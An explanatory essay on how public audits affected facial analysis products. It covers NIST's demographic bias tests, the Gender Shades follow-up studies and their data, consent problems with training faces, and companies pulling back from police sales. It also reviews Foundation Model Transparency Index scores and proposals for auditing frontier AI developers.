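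In December 2019, Grother and colleagues provided much better evidence about the industry by testing 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. On high-quality photos from applications for immigration benefits, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False matches were also two to five times as common for women as for men with most algorithms.

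African-American women, a group that Gender Shades had led people to worry about, had higher rates of false matches in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, according to a NIST summary. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches, and several developed in China did well on East Asian faces. When the algorithms compared pairs of mugshots, they missed the fewest true matches for Black people.

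These findings show that Amazon's critics were right to suspect that recognition software also had demographic biases, but do not show that Rekognition had them. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, not finished commercial products. Wood said that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS, but that Amazon would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test. Johnson criticised Amazon for not letting the government assess its algorithm as other companies had.

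Gender classifiers and face recognition systems can both do worse on Black women without failing on the same photos. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the errors overlap, using the MORPH mugshots, three gender classifiers and two recognition systems. They found that photos in which a classifier got the person's gender wrong were slightly less likely than others to lead to a false match, but more likely to lead to a missed match.

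They suggest that if a classifier labels one woman "male" and another "female", a recognition system will probably also give their faces a lower similarity score, which would explain the lower risk of false matches. When the classifier had mislabelled both people, their similarity scores were usually higher than average, but such pairs were rare. With Microsoft's classifier, there were about 52 pairs of African-American women with one mislabelled photo for every pair with two. Photos of the same person had lower similarity scores on average if the classifier had mislabelled at least one of them, which makes a missed match more likely.

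Going by Qiu and colleagues' evidence, the women whose gender Amazon's product got wrong in 2018 would have been more likely to experience a missed match, which could lock a woman out of her phone. They would have been slightly less likely to experience a false match, which could make her a suspect.

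## What naming left unfixed, and what it cost

Gender Shades ranked companies only on gender classification. Their products could also estimate age, detect smiles and identify celebrities, and a company could improve its gender classifier without changing any of these. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues tested the other tasks as well. Two products that now classified gender almost equally well for every group still had gaps of nearly 30 percentage points when estimating age.

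### Fixing only what was tested

The test used CelebSET, a benchmark of 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities, with 20 people in each of the four groups and 20 photos of each person. In October 2019 Raji and colleagues ran the photos through products from Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had named, and from Clarifai, which none had covered. They counted an age estimate as correct if it fell within an eight-year margin. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each product's best and worst groups. For face detection, it gives the difference in average precision, a related measure.

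| Product | Gender | Age | Smile | Celebrity's name | Face detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 8.02 | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 9.75 | 6.71 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 3.00 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps in gender classification and their largest in age estimation, while Clarifai had its largest gap in gender classification. All three companies' products did worst on darker-skinned women at both tasks. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to reduce bias only in the tasks that auditors tested.

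The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Microsoft's product got the gender right in all but one of the 1,600 photos, which left almost no room for a gap between groups. On age, which is harder to judge, Microsoft was right 74% of the time and Amazon 58%, so accuracy could differ much more between groups. Amazon and Clarifai also had gaps below one point in face detection, although neither Gender Shades nor the 2018 re-test had ranked companies on it. Clarifai has no earlier result to compare with, as was the case for Amazon and Kairos in 2018.

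Each group also had only twenty people, so a product that always misjudges one woman loses five points of accuracy on her group. Clarifai's gender gap could therefore come from about four women, and Microsoft's age gap from about six. The groups differed in age, too. Lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and darker-skinned women 37. Those were Microsoft's best and worst groups, so the difference could explain part of its age gap. It is less likely to explain Amazon's age gap, because Amazon did best on lighter-skinned men, who averaged 39.

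In *Two-Face* (2021), Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues retested Microsoft's and Amazon's products on CelebSET. Both still classified gender almost perfectly, but accuracy on age had fallen by 21 points for Microsoft and 17 for Amazon. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that fixing one task may have damaged another. Stricter marking may also explain the drop, since they accepted estimates up to four years too high or too low, whereas the 2019 margin may have been eight years in each direction. They also write that bias in age prediction had increased, but the gaps they found in age accuracy, 16 points for Microsoft and 19 for Amazon, are smaller than those of 2019.

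Their results on other photos are stronger evidence that the companies had left faults in place. The Chicago Face Database contains 597 high-quality portraits taken in standard lighting. On these, Face++ was 21 percentage points less accurate at classifying gender for Black women than for its best groups. By 2018, its error gap had fallen to 3.6 points on the PPB, the benchmark for which it had been publicly criticized. Amazon's gap on the portraits was 7.7 points and Microsoft's was about one.

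Microsoft did badly on a third set, 7,000 lower-quality photos from FairFace. It was 20 percentage points less accurate for Black men than for Latina women. Its overall accuracy was about 80%, and it found a face in only 82% of the photos, so most of its errors were probably undetected faces, which Gender Shades would not have counted.

### Consent and lost access

A company that wants to close a gap between groups usually looks for more varied training data, which in this field means people's faces. IBM built Diversity in Faces, a dataset of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in response to the weaknesses that Gender Shades had exposed. The uploaders had chosen Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a photo. But as Raji and colleagues point out, neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to the photos being used in a facial recognition dataset.

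This burden falls most heavily on the people the audit was meant to help, because a company that lacks images of darker-skinned people has to seek them out. Raji and colleagues also cite a startup's deal with the government of Zimbabwe for access to millions of citizens' faces through CCTV, airports and a national database. Nothing links that deal to Gender Shades, but it shows one way a company can get "more representative data".

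The auditors had the same problem with CelebSET. They acknowledge that the celebrities never consented and that asking them was not realistic. They took the photos from IMDB-WIKI, a public dataset with far fewer photos of Black people than of white people, so balancing the groups meant using a larger share of the photos of Black people. Raji and colleagues say that a Black person's photo was twice as likely to end up in CelebSET as a white person's. Their counts imply a factor of about eleven, since they drew 800 of the 29,613 photos of Black people and 800 of the 338,896 photos of white people.

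Naming may also have made some products harder to test again. In September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition features from its public API, and after the 2019 paper Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues attribute these changes to companies becoming wary of audits, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Withdrawing a flawed product protects new customers, but existing business customers may keep using it, and outsiders can no longer check whether it has improved. IBM still had an error gap of 16.7 points in August 2018, and the sources on these audits cover no later test that shows whether the company closed it.

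### Objections to gender classification itself

Gender Shades and the 2018 re-test counted a correct gender label as a success. Critics of the technology object that correct labels can also do harm. A shop display that advertises make-up to everyone it labels "female" would treat people according to a stereotype even if it never made a mistake. Software with only two labels also has no correct label for many non-binary people, and can expose transgender people to further discrimination.

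By 2020 Raji and Buolamwini had accepted much of this criticism. In *Saving Face*, they and their co-authors warn auditors against making harmful tasks seem normal, and say that getting companies to improve gender classification may not have been the most ethical goal. The named companies had responded by giving their customers a more accurate tool for sorting people by gender.

Testing is justified despite this objection, because IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were already selling these classifiers, and proof that a product works poorly on darker-skinned women is also a reason not to buy it. But the objection does mean that a lower error rate is a poor measure of whether an audit has helped people.

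Raji and colleagues also worried about how lawmakers might use a good score. Several bills, or the memos accompanying them, recommended making audits such as Gender Shades a condition for accrediting face-processing software or for a moratorium on it. They think a good result can't justify allowing a product's use, although a bad one can justify stopping it. They describe CelebSET as "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". A benchmark covers only some people and tasks, and it doesn't settle whether anyone should use the product for that purpose at all.

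### The limits on police sales

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of the audited companies restricted their products within days of each other. IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

The timing of IBM's exit makes the protests a more likely cause than audits like Gender Shades, though Jaiswal and colleagues present the exit as a positive effect of such audits. More than two years had passed since Gender Shades, and Amazon had spent much of the time since January 2019 disputing the re-test and selling to police despite the researchers' open letter. The companies were also not reacting to a new error rate. Microsoft had almost eliminated its gap on the PPB by 2018 and still held back from police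 sales.

The audits gave campaigners evidence to use before the protests began. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop marketing facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Gender Shades probably helped make bias a familiar objection to the technology, so companies under pressure over racism in policing had an obvious product to withdraw.

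Some of the restrictions lasted. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in May 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would stop offering gender and age estimation in its face service, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Existing customers lost the features a year later. By mid-2023, two of the three gender classifiers Gender Shades had ranked were off the market.

### Ranking today's AI developers

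The closest recent parallel to Gender Shades is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. It scores what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its model.

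*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aims in part to encourage developers to share more information. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the project, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers let companies contest their scores before publication, much as Buolamwini and Gebru had given companies time to respond.

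Six companies have appeared in all three editions. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

All six scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Four companies were still above their starting scores, though Google by only a point, while Meta and OpenAI were well below theirs.

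AI developers became more open in 2024, but being asked for a report may have done more to cause this than being named in the earlier ranking. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index and found that all eight developers scored again had improved, by 19 points on average. In 2023 the researchers had searched for the information themselves, whereas in 2024 companies submitted reports and could include facts they had never published. On average, developers disclosed new information on nearly 17 indicators this way.

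Bommasani and colleagues took Raji and Buolamwini's re-test as a model for judging their own effect, and their data allow a similar comparison. They scored six developers for the first time in 2024. The published averages imply that these newcomers and the eight returning developers both averaged about 58, so having been ranked before gave companies no visible advantage. The newcomers may have learned from the 2023 ranking of their rivals, as Kairos may have learned from Gender Shades, and companies unwilling to disclose much could decline to take part.

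The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 across 13 companies, down from 58. But it made many indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, so part of the drop that gave Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* its title comes from the scoring. Anthropic's two scores are also less comparable because it submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

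Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Fourteen of the 19 developers the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2024, compared with only seven of 23 in 2025. Even under stricter scoring, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and the business software company Writer's rose from 56 to 72.

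Transparency may fade more easily than accuracy partly because a company has to disclose everything again for each new model, while it can reuse better training photos in its next gender classifier. Customers' needs also differ. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sold mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such buyers have more use for details about training data and risks than ordinary consumers do. If so, a public ranking puts little competitive pressure on a company whose customers don't consider disclosure when choosing products.

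This mixed record supports the view in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) that well-publicised audits have "occasionally" changed deployed models, and that disclosure does not guarantee accountability.

### What an auditor could learn from inside

Every test described so far relied on public products or on information that companies chose to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that such evidence is not enough to audit the most capable AI systems. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential material, including the inner workings of models, training processes, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm even when it is used only internally and no outsider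 can test it.

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible. They also want findings to lapse when a model changes enough to make the findings unreliable.

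*Saving Face* gives a small example of how accuracy tests can miss racial imbalance in the celebrities a product is able to name. Among the celebrities whose ethnicity Raji and colleagues could identify, 75% of those on Clarifai's list were white and 8% were Black, compared with 37% and 21% on a list they used to estimate Microsoft's. A test using only celebrities the product already knows would not reveal who is missing. Clarifai let its users see its list, but Amazon did not publish one, so the auditors could not check Amazon's product in the same way.

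Inside access would also have helped explain why Microsoft and Face++ updated their products, a question that the 2018 re-test left open and that more test photos could not settle. Development records and interviews could show when the two companies began work on the new versions, and whether their managers were worried about the private warning, the coming publicity or something else. They could also show whether anyone had trained a product on the PPB.

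But Buolamwini and Gebru, as outside testers, needed no company's permission to run their test or publish the names, and other researchers could repeat it. Invited auditors may lack that freedom. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers who grant confidential access today can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose safeguards for auditors' independence, but would let companies publish shortened or redacted reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators see the full version. If a company leaves out an embarrassing result, customers and journalists can't act on it.

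For that reason, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* argues that private disclosure cannot replace public transparency. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, calls for laws requiring companies to undergo independent audits against clear standards and to disclose the key findings. Under such laws, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by withdrawing its public API or declining to answer a questionnaire.
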